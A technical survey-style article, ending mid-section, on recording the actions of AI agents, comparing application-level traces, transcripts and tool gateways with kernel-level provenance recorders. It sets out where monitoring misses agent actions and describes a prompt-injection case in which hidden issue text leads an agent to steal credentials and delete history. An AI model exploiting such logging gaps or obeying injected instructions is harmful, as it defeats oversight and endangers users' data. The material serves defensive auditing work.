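# How completely the actions of autonomous AI agents are recorded: application-level and system-level provenance capture

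## What an agent does and what a provenance record keeps

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Agents edit files, run programs, query databases and send messages, often taking many steps without a person checking each one. A provenance record is a stored account of which actions occurred, what they used and what they produced. When something goes wrong, such as an email disclosing a customer's data, operators need this record to work out what the agent did and which step caused the harm.

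Software can record an agent's actions at two levels. In application-level capture, code in the agent's own software or in the tools it calls makes the record, so developers choose what to log. In system-level capture, the record is made by or through the operating system, which handles processes, files and network connections whether or not the agent's software reports them. Both miss some of what an agent does, and computer scientists worked out much of the reason in the 2000s while studying provenance for laboratory data and ordinary files.

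### The agent loop and the layers beneath it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out an action. After carrying it out, the harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

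The model only produces text. In one of Bolin's examples, it returns a call to a tool named `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory. The harness starts a process for the command, collects what the process prints, and adds that text to the prompt under the call's identifier. So the harness handles the command and the printed output, but a process can do much that it never prints. Bolin also notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, while the turn may end with only a one-line message about a new file.

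Five layers can take part in such an action. The top layer is the agent software, meaning the harness and its built-in tools. The process below it is a running program with its own memory, which can load libraries and start other processes. To open a file or reach the network, a process must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The network carries whatever leaves the machine. The last layer is a remote service, which runs on a computer with its own kernel and logs. Tools connect to these layers in different ways. Codex also accepts tools from separate servers that the user sets up, and Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox (the limits on file and network access) applies only to its own shell tool.

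A short invented run passes through every layer:

1. The agent calls a shell tool to run `build.py`.
2. A Python process starts.
3. A library that the script imports reads a credentials file.
4. The script writes `summary.csv`.
5. The script sends an encrypted request to a remote service.
6. The service changes a customer record.
7. A scheduled job later reads `summary.csv`.
8. The agent reports that it is done.

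No single record holds all eight.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)'s *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a common vocabulary for describing provenance, or where things came from, in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity's existence or another agent's actions.

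Because an entity is defined by its "fixed aspects", one thing can be several entities as it changes. A car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities, and the drive is then an activity that used the first and generated the second. Likewise, the customer record in event 6 is one entity before the change and another after it. PROV also defines "agent" much more broadly than "AI agent", to include people, companies and grammar checkers. In the example, the user and the AI agent are both PROV agents, linked by delegation. The user gives the AI agent authority for the task but keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

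A provenance graph is a provenance record in the form of nodes and labelled edges. Here is a small one for part of the run:

```
scheduled job
   | used
   v
summary.csv
   | wasGeneratedBy
   v
Python process -- wasAssociatedWith --> AI agent -- actedOnBehalfOf --> user
   | used
   v
credentials file
```

The job and the process are activities, and the two files are entities. Each vertical arrow points from a later item back to one it depended on. Someone who finds a stray password in the scheduled job's output could start at the top and follow the arrows down to the credentials file.

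That path would give an investigator a lead, but it would not prove that `summary.csv` derives from the credentials file. W3C warns that an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first, as when a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. The library may have read the credentials only to log in to the remote service. To add a derivation edge between the two files, the investigator needs evidence about what happened inside the process, and the standard deliberately does not specify where that evidence comes from.

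Most agent developers start with an application trace, the stored model calls, tool calls and results that application-level capture produces. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, treats traces as raw material. Provenance adds typed relations between the items, and in the survey's scheme the order of two steps is not enough to relate them.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the W3C vocabulary to AI agents. It represents the AI agent as a PROV agent, each tool execution and model invocation as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. Its test case was a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent chooses the control setting for each printed layer and a bad choice can carry over into the layers above. A tool appears in the provenance graph only if a developer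 has decided beforehand to put a marker, called a decorator, on the function that implements it. The decorator captures the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs.

### Disclosed and observed provenance

*Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*, a 2006 paper by Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues at Harvard, distinguishes disclosed provenance from observed provenance. Disclosed provenance is what users or applications give to a provenance system, which only stores it and answers queries. Observed provenance is what the system derives from the operations that pass through it, without help from the user or the application.

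The group's own observing system was PASS, a modified Linux. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes it without using either term, and gives the example of the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of file `a` into file `b`. When the process starts, kernel code attaches the program's name, command line, environment and kernel version to it. When the process reads `a`, the code adds `a` to the process's provenance. When the process writes `b`, the code passes all of that provenance to `b`. PASS does this for every program on the machine, and nobody has to alter the programs.

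System-level capture fills the record with things that may not matter. PASS does not follow data inside a process, so it treats everything a process has read as a possible ancestor of everything the process writes afterwards. This can produce wrong links, which Braun and colleagues call false provenance. Other links are correct but baffling. In early experiments, the developers of PASS found `/bin/mount`, the program that attaches disks, in the ancestry of files they had made with commands as simple as `sort a > b`, because the standard C library had read a table that `mount` keeps up to date.

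Other information never reaches an observing system. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues call this opaque provenance, and their examples are data from a user, from another computer or from a file system that does not track provenance. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, an earlier technical report by Seltzer, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, describes a case that involves only one computer. A graphical program offers a menu of analysis algorithms, and the user's choice shapes the output. The operating system cannot identify the algorithms or even detect that they exist.

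With disclosed provenance, by contrast, the application can record that it ran a particular analysis with particular parameters, in terms its users understand, but the record covers only tools that somebody has adapted. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, 2009) describes cases where neither kind of record was enough. In one, a scientist runs a workflow on Monday, a colleague changes an input file on the server on Tuesday, and Wednesday's run gives a different answer. The workflow engine's record shows two identical runs. The operating system's record includes the changed input but cannot establish that it was used to produce Wednesday's output.

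Another case came from real data, about 400 experiments on cracks in 60 specimens. A Python script opened every data file to decide which ones to plot, so PASS listed them all as sources of the plot. Provenance-aware Python code could identify which documents the script had actually used, but not which files they had come from. The group's remedy was a programming interface that lets an application pass its own provenance to the kernel with the data it writes, so both accounts end up in one graph. The interface works only for applications whose developers adopt it.

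Provenance from agents is hard to class as either observed or disclosed. Braun and colleagues had similar trouble with workflow engines, which observe steps as they execute, but only the steps in a plan that the user supplied. They eventually classed workflow engines as disclosed. An agent's harness can log each tool call as it dispatches it, so the record does not depend on the model reporting the call, but the log covers only what the developer's code handles.

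Event 8 is weaker evidence than a logged tool call, because the agent can report that it is done whether or not `build.py` worked. Wang and colleagues sort provenance links into three classes: instrumented links, which the runtime emitted; inferred links, which a person or a model judged afterwards; and declared links, which the agent asserted. They rank declared links lowest, and include links taken from the model's written reasoning in that class, because a model can cite a passage it did not use. For inferred links, Blount, Chapman and colleagues have proposed "possible provenance", which relaxes the older requirement that provenance be directly observed.

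### Completeness, fidelity and integrity

The 2006 PASS paper claims that system-level capture provides a completeness "difficult or impossible to achieve with application-level solutions". It describes the prototype's provenance as complete for computations that stay within a process, but says the prototype does not yet create provenance for files sent across the network. These statements are consistent because completeness has a definite meaning only for a stated kind of action, where it is the share of actions of that kind that were recorded.

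A record's completeness score can depend on the list it is checked against. If the list for the example run is "tool calls", its only item is event 1, and any record containing that event is complete. If the list is "files read", it includes at least the script, the credentials file and `summary.csv`, and the same record may score close to zero. The 2009 version of PASS intercepted ten named system calls, including those for starting programs and for opening, reading and writing files. None of the ten opens a network connection, so a record could score perfectly on that list without containing event 5.

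A list of actions also has to define what counts as one action. Programs commonly read large files in blocks of about 4 kilobytes, so reading a 40-megabyte file once takes roughly ten thousand read calls. PASS recorded such repeated reads as one link between the file and the process. This loses thousands of actions if each read call counts as one, but none if reading the whole file is a single action.

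*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an AI agent's "policy-relevant actions": tool invocations, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. It leaves out the model's internal states. The list is sensible for an auditor checking rules, but it doesn't help with the harder task of finding out how many such actions took place, including those nobody logged. The same difficulty arises with the phases of a run, such as retries and approvals. A gap in the record can mean that a phase never happened or that nothing recorded it, and the paper treats telling the two apart as an open problem.

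Fidelity is how much of the needed detail the record keeps for each action it contains. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a database. The log contains the call but neither the query nor the data returned, so the action counts towards completeness even though an auditor cannot reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a software-checkable rule depends on a field, and that field is missing from every entry that could show whether the rule was broken, then the rule is undecidable from that record, however many events it holds. For example, suppose a rule forbids programs from contacting an outside service after reading a credentials file. If a log lists every file read in order but omits the file names, an auditor cannot tell from it whether a program that read a file and then contacted an outside service broke the rule.

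Integrity is assurance that nobody altered or deleted the record after the event. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, cryptographic hashes chain the entries together, so changing one breaks the links after it. At level 3, the entries carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them. Even level 3 can't make up for poor capture, because the signatures will still verify if the recorder never logged the read of the credentials file.

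Strong integrity also seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared, and conclude that a trace without these protections is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. If an agent's harness keeps its log in an ordinary file under the user's account, and `build.py` runs under the same account with no sandbox, the script can rewrite the log. An independent record, kept by a component that the agent cannot write to, removes this particular risk.

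## Capture inside the agent's software

Application-level capture usually starts with a few lines of code around a function that the harness already calls. The result can be a set of timed entries in a monitoring product, a transcript on disk, a provenance graph, or the log of a gateway that tool calls must pass through. All of these depend on the software that handles the model's requests, so they have access to the agent's instructions and messages, but they also have most of the same gaps.

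### From a function call to a stored span

Suppose a harness has a function that runs shell commands, and a developer wants a record of each use. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies libraries and formats for this. In Python, the developer can wrap the command like this:

```python
def run_shell(command):
    with tracer.start_as_current_span("execute_tool shell") as span:
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.operation.name", "execute_tool")
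        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.name", "shell")
        return subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True)
```

The `with` line opens a span, which is a timed record of one operation. The next two lines attach labelled values, called attributes. When the command finishes, the library closes the span and adds the end time.

Every span has its own identifier, its parent's identifier and a trace identifier that all the spans in a run share. The library keeps the current identifiers in the harness's memory, so a span that opens inside another one becomes its child. If the harness calls a web service, it can send the identifiers in a request header. The service can add its own spans to the same trace if it is also instrumented.

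For the `build.py` run, the trace might contain four spans:

```
invoke_agent report-helper
 |-- chat                   the model asks for the shell tool
 |-- execute_tool shell     the harness runs build.py
 |-- chat                   the model reports that it is done
```

Another part of the library, the exporter, sends finished spans to a store, often through a separate program called a collector. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes a collector that receives spans, converts them to a common scheme, redacts sensitive content and exports the rest. The store may be a product such as Langfuse, an open-source platform where developers can browse a run as a set of nested steps. The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026. Anhaia's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) cites the deal as a reason to record in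 a standard format, so that developers don't depend on any one vendor.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

The runs of different agents are much easier to search together if their developers use the same names for what they record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for model calls and tool executions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent, with attributes for the agent's name, version and conversation.

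The names are still changing. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the attribute that identifies the model's provider. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tool servers. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release in the new repository. Recording code written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in the same company can record the same action using different names.

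Companies are adopting the format anyway. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Somebody still has to connect each agent framework to the conventions. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this involves finding places in the framework to attach the recording code, mapping its operations to the standard names, testing the output, and repeating some of this whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

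OpenTelemetry recommends that a span include a tool's name and call identifier, but it makes the tool's arguments and result opt-in, along with the system instructions and the messages sent to and returned by the model. It gives storage costs and privacy as reasons. In the `build.py` run, the default span for event 1 would show that the agent used `shell` for a few seconds, but not which command it ran. An auditor could not distinguish a build from the deletion of a directory.

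Developers can turn on content capture and either put the content on the spans or store it elsewhere with a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive or high-volume content, because the operator can then restrict who reads it. Leaving content out is still common advice. The developer guide *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, December 2026), for example, recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default.

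### Session transcripts

Some agent programs keep a much fuller history of their own because they need it to resume a conversation. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the files left behind by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The researchers installed it on a Debian Linux virtual machine, saved a disk image after each of a series of actions, and compared consecutive images to find which files each action had created or changed.

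Most of the evidence was in a hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The main locations, relative to that folder except for the last, were:

| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | Messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results |
| `agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json` | Index of sessions, with settings such as the model used |
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier configuration, including permissions |
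| `workspace/*.md` | The agent's persona, user profile and long-term notes |
| `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs/` | Scheduled tasks and a log of each time they ran |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Tasks the agent handed to subagents |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Runtime events, including the start and end of tool calls |

The session files contain the most information. They record each tool call's identifier, tool name and arguments, and a later entry with the same identifier contains the output and an error flag. Shell commands may also have an exit code and a duration. The runtime logs use the same identifiers, so an investigator can compare the two. If a call appears in the logs but not in the session file, somebody may have edited the session file.

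OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logger starts up or its configuration changes. An investigator who arrives two days after an incident may therefore find only the session file, with no other OpenClaw record to check it against. Deleted sessions last longer than the logs because OpenClaw renames their files instead of erasing them.

OpenClaw also does not store the exact text it sends to the model at each step, so the transcript lacks part of what shaped the agent's decisions. An investigator can partly rebuild the agent's notes from the `read`, `write` and `edit` calls in the session file, but this misses any change that the user or another program made directly. If a user edits a note by hand and the agent later acts on it, the session file may contain the action but not the edit that led to it.

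An investigator also can't count on always finding the same kind of action in the same file. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a notes file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. Their study covered one version of one program on one operating system, and it excluded main memory and network traffic. It is good evidence of where OpenClaw stores data, but it doesn't measure what share of the agent's actions the files contain.

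Other agent programs may leave much less evidence of their actions. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems. That study had recovered no structured log of tool calls, and AutoGen's developers had by then deprecated its runtime logging.

### Building a provenance graph

Two research systems are designed to supply the links between steps that a trace or transcript lacks. One adds recording code to the agent, and the other works from existing logs.

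PROV-AGENT supplements its decorators on tool functions with `FlowceptLLM`, a wrapper around the model client that records each prompt, response and model setting. When a tool calls a model, the system links the tool execution to that model call with the PROV relation `wasInformedBy`. In the metal-printing workflow, an engineer could start from a badly printed layer, find the agent's decision about it, and follow the links to the prompt, the scores in the prompt and the sensor data the scores came from.

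Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It shows that the graph can be used to answer questions of this kind when developers have instrumented every relevant step, but it doesn't test how often developers miss a step. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs no recording code in the agent because it works from a finished log. The program extracts identifying strings from each tool's response, such as file names, storage identifiers and web addresses. If one of those strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the program draws an exact edge from the earlier output to that call. Weaker matches, such as a shared search term, become candidate edges. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the program accepts only those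 that refer to real nodes and are consistent with the order of events. The program labels each edge with how it was derived, so a reader can ignore those based on the model's proposals.

If `build.py` prints "wrote summary.csv" and the agent later opens that file with another tool, AgentTrails could link the two calls. Without that output, there is no string to match and so no exact edge. Even a correct match on the name can mislead, because another program may have overwritten the file between the two calls.

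Wu and colleagues annotated 10 traces by hand, with 234 dependency edges. They call the preliminary results promising, but a full evaluation was still under way. Such a test would measure how well the program recovers links between logged steps, but it would not reveal steps missing from the log.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway sits between the model's request and the tool, so it can both record and stop a call. Nian and colleagues report testing one called Aegis. Before a tool runs, Aegis extracts all the text in the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and checks it against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It logs the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and cryptographically protects the log against later changes.

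Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, which included prompt injection and data theft, before they had any effect. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users are unlikely to notice this, since a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

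The delay figures are convincing evidence that a gateway can record every call it handles without slowing an agent much. The attack result is weaker evidence. The 48 attacks were chosen by hand, and even with a random sample of that size, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. False alarms could also be a problem, because if the harmless calls in the test were typical, a turn with 300 tool calls would produce three or four.

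None of these numbers measures completeness, because Aegis handles only the calls that developers route through it. If an agent uses a tool that bypasses the gateway, the log will have no entry for it. Even when a call does go through the gateway, Aegis doesn't record what the tool does while it runs. For event 1, the log would contain only the command that runs `build.py` and whatever the script prints.

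Other designs have the same boundary. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy and signs a record of the decision, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places a gateway between agents and all of their tool servers, and logs every call with its trace identifier so that operators can match it to the agent's spans. It also explains that a gateway needs to see the arguments of a call, because a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running is usually harmless but shuts the service down if the number is set to zero. Calls to a tool that runs inside the harness would not pass through such a gateway unless developers deliberately routed them there.

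Many agent projects lack detailed security logs. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no log of security events in 40% of the projects it examined, structured logs with details such as times and user identities in 20%, and tamper-evident logs in 5%.

### Actions that escape

The largest gap comes from child processes, the programs that a tool starts. The wrapper around `run_shell` is code in the harness, but the command runs in a separate process that doesn't contain the wrapper. A harness can pass the trace identifier to the new program, for example in an environment variable, but the program needs code to read it and open spans. If a build script starts a compiler, a test runner and an upload program, the trace may contain only one span.

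Agents make this harder by writing many of the programs they run, often moments before running them, so nobody has had time to add recording code. Automatic instrumentation can help with some Python scripts by replacing functions in well-known libraries with wrapped versions when the program starts, but only if the script is launched with the instrumentation enabled. It doesn't work for a native program such as `curl`, which is compiled to machine code and has no Python functions to replace.

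Even inside an instrumented process, coverage depends on which libraries are instrumented. In event 3, a library that `build.py` imports reads a credentials file. That library may in turn have loaded another one, unknown to the script's author, to do the reading. A developer who has wrapped only the network library would get a span for the web request but not for the file read.

Some tools never get a wrapper. OpenTelemetry asks developers to instrument by hand any tool calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover, so those calls are recorded only if developers remember to do this. Nian and colleagues suggest scanning an agent's code before deployment for places where it calls a tool without logging the call. The scan can find these gaps, but it can't recover what the agent did with the tools.

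Even when a step has a span, its retries and fallbacks can go unrecorded. Holloran recommends one span per logical call, so if a client library makes three attempts within a call, the trace may show only one slow success. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way around it.

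Sampling and crashes keep some spans from being recorded. To save money, operators often keep only a fraction of traces, such as one in ten. A common method chooses which traces to keep as each one begins, so a run that later deletes a database may go unrecorded. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this with an optional hook that can upload prompts and outputs to separate storage even when sampling discards the span. Crashes lose spans because the library exports a span only after it ends, and usually sends spans in batches. If the harness crashes during a command, it loses the command's open span and any finished spans still waiting in memory.

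Developers can fix several of these problems in the harness by wrapping every tool, giving each retry a span and turning sampling off. They cannot instrument every child process in advance, because a shell tool can start almost any program.

Here is how the eight events would appear in three kinds of record, assuming that nobody has instrumented `build.py` or the programs it uses:

| Event | Default spans | Transcript with full content | Gateway log |
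|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent calls the shell tool | Tool name and times, no command | Command and printed output | Command, printed output and policy decision |
| 2. Python process starts | Implied by event 1 | Implied by event 1 | Implied by event 1 |
| 3. Library reads credentials | Missing | Only if printed | Only if printed |
| 4. Script writes `summary.csv` | Missing | Only if printed | Only if printed |
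| 5. Script sends a request | Missing | Only if printed | Only if printed |
| 6. Service changes a record | Missing | Only if printed | Only if printed |
| 7. Scheduled job reads the file | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 8. Agent reports that it is done | A model call, without its text | Full message | Missing, unless model traffic also passes through |

If `build.py` prints nothing, even the best of these records directly contains only two of the eight events. Printed output is weak evidence for events 3 to 6, because a script can print that it wrote a file when the write failed.

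### Prompts, reasons and approvals

Recording inside the agent's software is useful because it captures information the operating system does not ordinarily record. The kernel starts a Python process the same way whether a user asked for a report, the agent misread a request, or a stranger planted an instruction in a web page. The harness handles the text that distinguishes these cases.

Gruber and Hilgert use that text to sort an agent's actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, those it started on its own, and those whose origin is unclear. This sorting can go wrong when OpenClaw hands a task to a subagent, because the subagent's session file labels the instructions as coming from a user, although the main agent wrote them. An investigator has to find the call that started the subagent to avoid blaming the wrong party.

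Capture inside the agent's software can also record approvals. OpenClaw can hold a risky tool call until a person approves it, and Aegis records the wait and the approval as separate events. A deletion that a manager approved would probably look the same in a list of system calls as one that nobody knew about.

The agent's stated reasons are also useful, but less reliable. OpenClaw can store only the reasoning text that the model's provider returns, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model informative, but they also cite research showing that models often fail to mention the cues that influenced their answers. An investigator can treat a stated reason as a lead and check it against the tool calls and the text that the model received.

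A scenario in *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters whether a log keeps the text that tools return. A developer asks OpenClaw to summarise recent issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent obeys, and the logs contain only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations". Because the hidden instructions reached the model as tool output, a transcript with full content would include them, and an investigator could see why the agent opened the credentials file. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings would omit them.

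## Capture in the operating system

An agent's software cannot record most of what its child processes do, but those processes need system calls to open files, start other programs or send data. Recording these calls in the kernel therefore covers programs that no developer has instrumented, including those the agent has just written.

In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) compare the ways of recording activity in the Linux kernel. They note that kernel records are harder to interpret than application records but can be collected for any application. An attack that corrupts a program's memory may not appear in kernel records, but the attacker's next steps usually will.

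### From a file write to a stored event

In event 4 of the example run, `build.py` writes `summary.csv`. Suppose the machine runs CamFlow, a provenance recorder for Linux that Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) describe in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*. The write would then go through roughly these steps:

1. Python makes a `write` system call, which gives the number of an open file, the memory address of the text and its length.
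2. The kernel makes basic checks, such as whether the file is open for writing.
3. The kernel reaches a hook, which is a point where it runs extra code. This hook belongs to Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that lets security software allow or refuse an operation.
4. CamFlow's code runs last at the hook, after any other security software has allowed the write. It checks its filters and puts an entry in a buffer in memory.
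5. The kernel carries out the write and returns control to Python.
6. A program outside the kernel reads the buffer and stores the entry or sends it elsewhere.

In simplified form, with invented numbers, the stored entry might look like this:

```
type       write
activity   process 7731, version 4
entity     inode 51964, version 1
date       2026-12-01 16:43:30
allowed    true
offset     0
```

The entry contains neither the name `summary.csv` nor the text that the script wrote. An inode is the kernel's record of a file. CamFlow stores the file's path as a separate node in the graph, so an investigator has to follow a link to find the name.

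The hook runs before the write, so the entry is evidence only that the kernel allowed the write. The write can still fail after CamFlow has recorded it, for example if the disk is full.

### Where recording code can attach

Recording code does not have to use LSM hooks. Houssel and colleagues compare five approaches, two of which run outside the kernel:

| Approach | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
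| `ptrace` | A tracing program attaches to a process and follows its system calls | Slow, with no view of network packets or the kernel's internal events |
| File-system snapshots | A program compares copies of the file system made at intervals | No processes or network activity, and no file changes that somebody undoes between copies |
| Linux audit system (`auditd`) | Code built into the kernel reports selected system calls | Inefficient when events arrive quickly for long periods, and slow to adapt |
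| Separate kernel module | Code compiled outside the main kernel project runs inside the kernel | Each kernel version needs its own build, and a bug can crash the machine |
| eBPF | The kernel checks a small program for safety, then runs it at chosen points | Coverage and reliability depend on the points chosen |

`ptrace` is still useful where an operator cannot access the host machine, as in some cloud services. The audit system is common in research, and four of the eight provenance systems in the survey use it. It produces a flat list of events, which other software must turn into a graph. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) warns that it is harder to ensure that a graph built this way is complete or correct.

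Houssel and colleagues consider eBPF the most promising approach, because it is the only one of the five they rate as good on efficiency, visibility and safety together. There are four main types of eBPF program for recording provenance. They differ in where they attach:

| Program type | Attaches to | First kernel version | Extra processor time, file test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM | The kernel's security checks | 5.7 | 7.27% |
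| Tracing | The start or end of most kernel functions | 5.5 | 10.01% |
| Kprobe | Nearly any kernel function, by way of an interrupt | 4.1 | 12.99% |
| Tracepoint | Fixed points that kernel developers have marked, including the start and end of system calls | 4.7 | Not comparable |

The percentages come from a test in which a program wrote 50,000 files and the recorder had to capture only the file creations that the kernel's security checks allowed. Tracing and kprobe programs need two attachments, one to read the details at the start of the check and another to check at the end whether the kernel refused the operation. An LSM program that runs after all other security modules needs only one, because a refused operation never reaches it. Tracepoint programs cannot attach to the security checks, so they have no figure in this test.

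LSM programs can also record a single container, a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and recorded one of them. In a test that repeatedly started processes, attaching the program to that container alone added 0.45% to processor time. Running the program for both containers added 0.85% when the program itself discarded the unwanted events, and 1.66% when they were discarded after capture.

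Limiting the recorder to a container is convenient for agents, because many operators already run each agent in its own container. But the recorder can then miss the consequences of the agent's actions. If the scheduled job in event 7 runs outside the container, the recorder would have no entry for the job reading `summary.csv`.

### The reference-monitor standard

Computer scientists set requirements for this kind of component long before eBPF existed. A reference monitor is the part of a system that decides whether each access to data is allowed. It must handle every relevant access (known as complete mediation), resist tampering, and be simple enough that someone can verify it works.

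*Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) applies these requirements to provenance. Complete mediation guards against missing entries, which can break the chain between an attack and its effects, and tamper resistance guards against false entries, which can implicate an innocent program. Verification lets others know that the recorder has both properties.

A recorder that intercepts every system call still falls short of the standard, because the kernel does not make system calls to itself. When a process runs a script directly, for example, the kernel finds and loads the script's interpreter without a second system call. Pohly and colleagues therefore argue that recorders should watch access to the kernel's objects, such as files, sockets and processes, whether an application or the kernel started the operation.

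### Three designs built on security hooks

LSM hooks were an obvious choice because kernel developers had placed them for access control, and other researchers had repeatedly checked their placement. Hi-Fi records provenance from 25 of these hooks, which cover files, program starts, changes of user, sockets, message queues and shared memory. Recording begins during kernel startup and continues until shutdown. To keep the trusted code small, the code in the kernel only writes a log, and a separate program does any complicated processing.

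Pohly and colleagues tested Hi-Fi with a program that imitated an attacker by creating a hidden account, arranging to survive a restart and sending out sensitive data. Hi-Fi's record contained evidence of each action. The test shows that Hi-Fi can capture several common kinds of malicious behaviour, but it can't establish complete mediation, because the researchers chose the actions and already knew what to look for. Hi-Fi slowed most system calls by less than 1% and `read` by 6%.

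In 2015, Bates, Tian and colleagues introduced Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*. LPM adds more than 170 provenance hooks to the kernel, one directly after each LSM authorization hook. It therefore records an operation only after the security check has allowed it, and misses refused attempts. Bates and colleagues accept this because a refused operation does not affect any data, and they suggest looking for refusals in the security software's own log. But someone investigating an agent may particularly want to know that it tried to read a credentials file and was refused.

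If LPM cannot create a record, it refuses the operation. An attacker who exhausts the recorder's resources can therefore halt the machine, but cannot use it without leaving a record. Few companies would accept this design for an ordinary server, but it might suit a machine that runs a high-risk agent.

LPM relies on a security policy to protect the recorder and its storage from tampering. A chip in the computer can also prove to other machines which kernel the computer started. These protections assume that the kernel is trustworthy, since code inside the kernel can change any of the kernel's memory. Bates and colleagues argued that LPM inherits complete mediation from the LSM hooks, whose placement earlier researchers had verified, but they did not verify LPM independently.

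CamFlow was an attempt to make this kind of recorder practical to maintain. Two of its developers had worked on PASS and LPM, and had given up updating either for new kernels. PASS changed 87 existing kernel files and LPM changed 74, while CamFlow changed nine. It uses LSM hooks where possible, plus one from Netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering framework, because LSM had no suitable hook for outgoing packets.

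With CamFlow recording everything, compiling the Linux kernel took 2% longer and a simulated email server took 11% longer. One operation in the Redis database lost 22% of its speed. CamFlow can also record only selected programs, files or users to reduce the amount of data. Pasquier and colleagues warn that such a record is no longer guaranteed to be complete, so operators have to know in advance what they will need to learn from it.

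### Checking which paths reach a hook

LPM's argument relies on earlier researchers' verification of the LSM hooks. Georget and colleagues point out that this verification covered only access control. An access control system can check a program once and then let it move data freely, but a provenance recorder needs an event whenever information moves.

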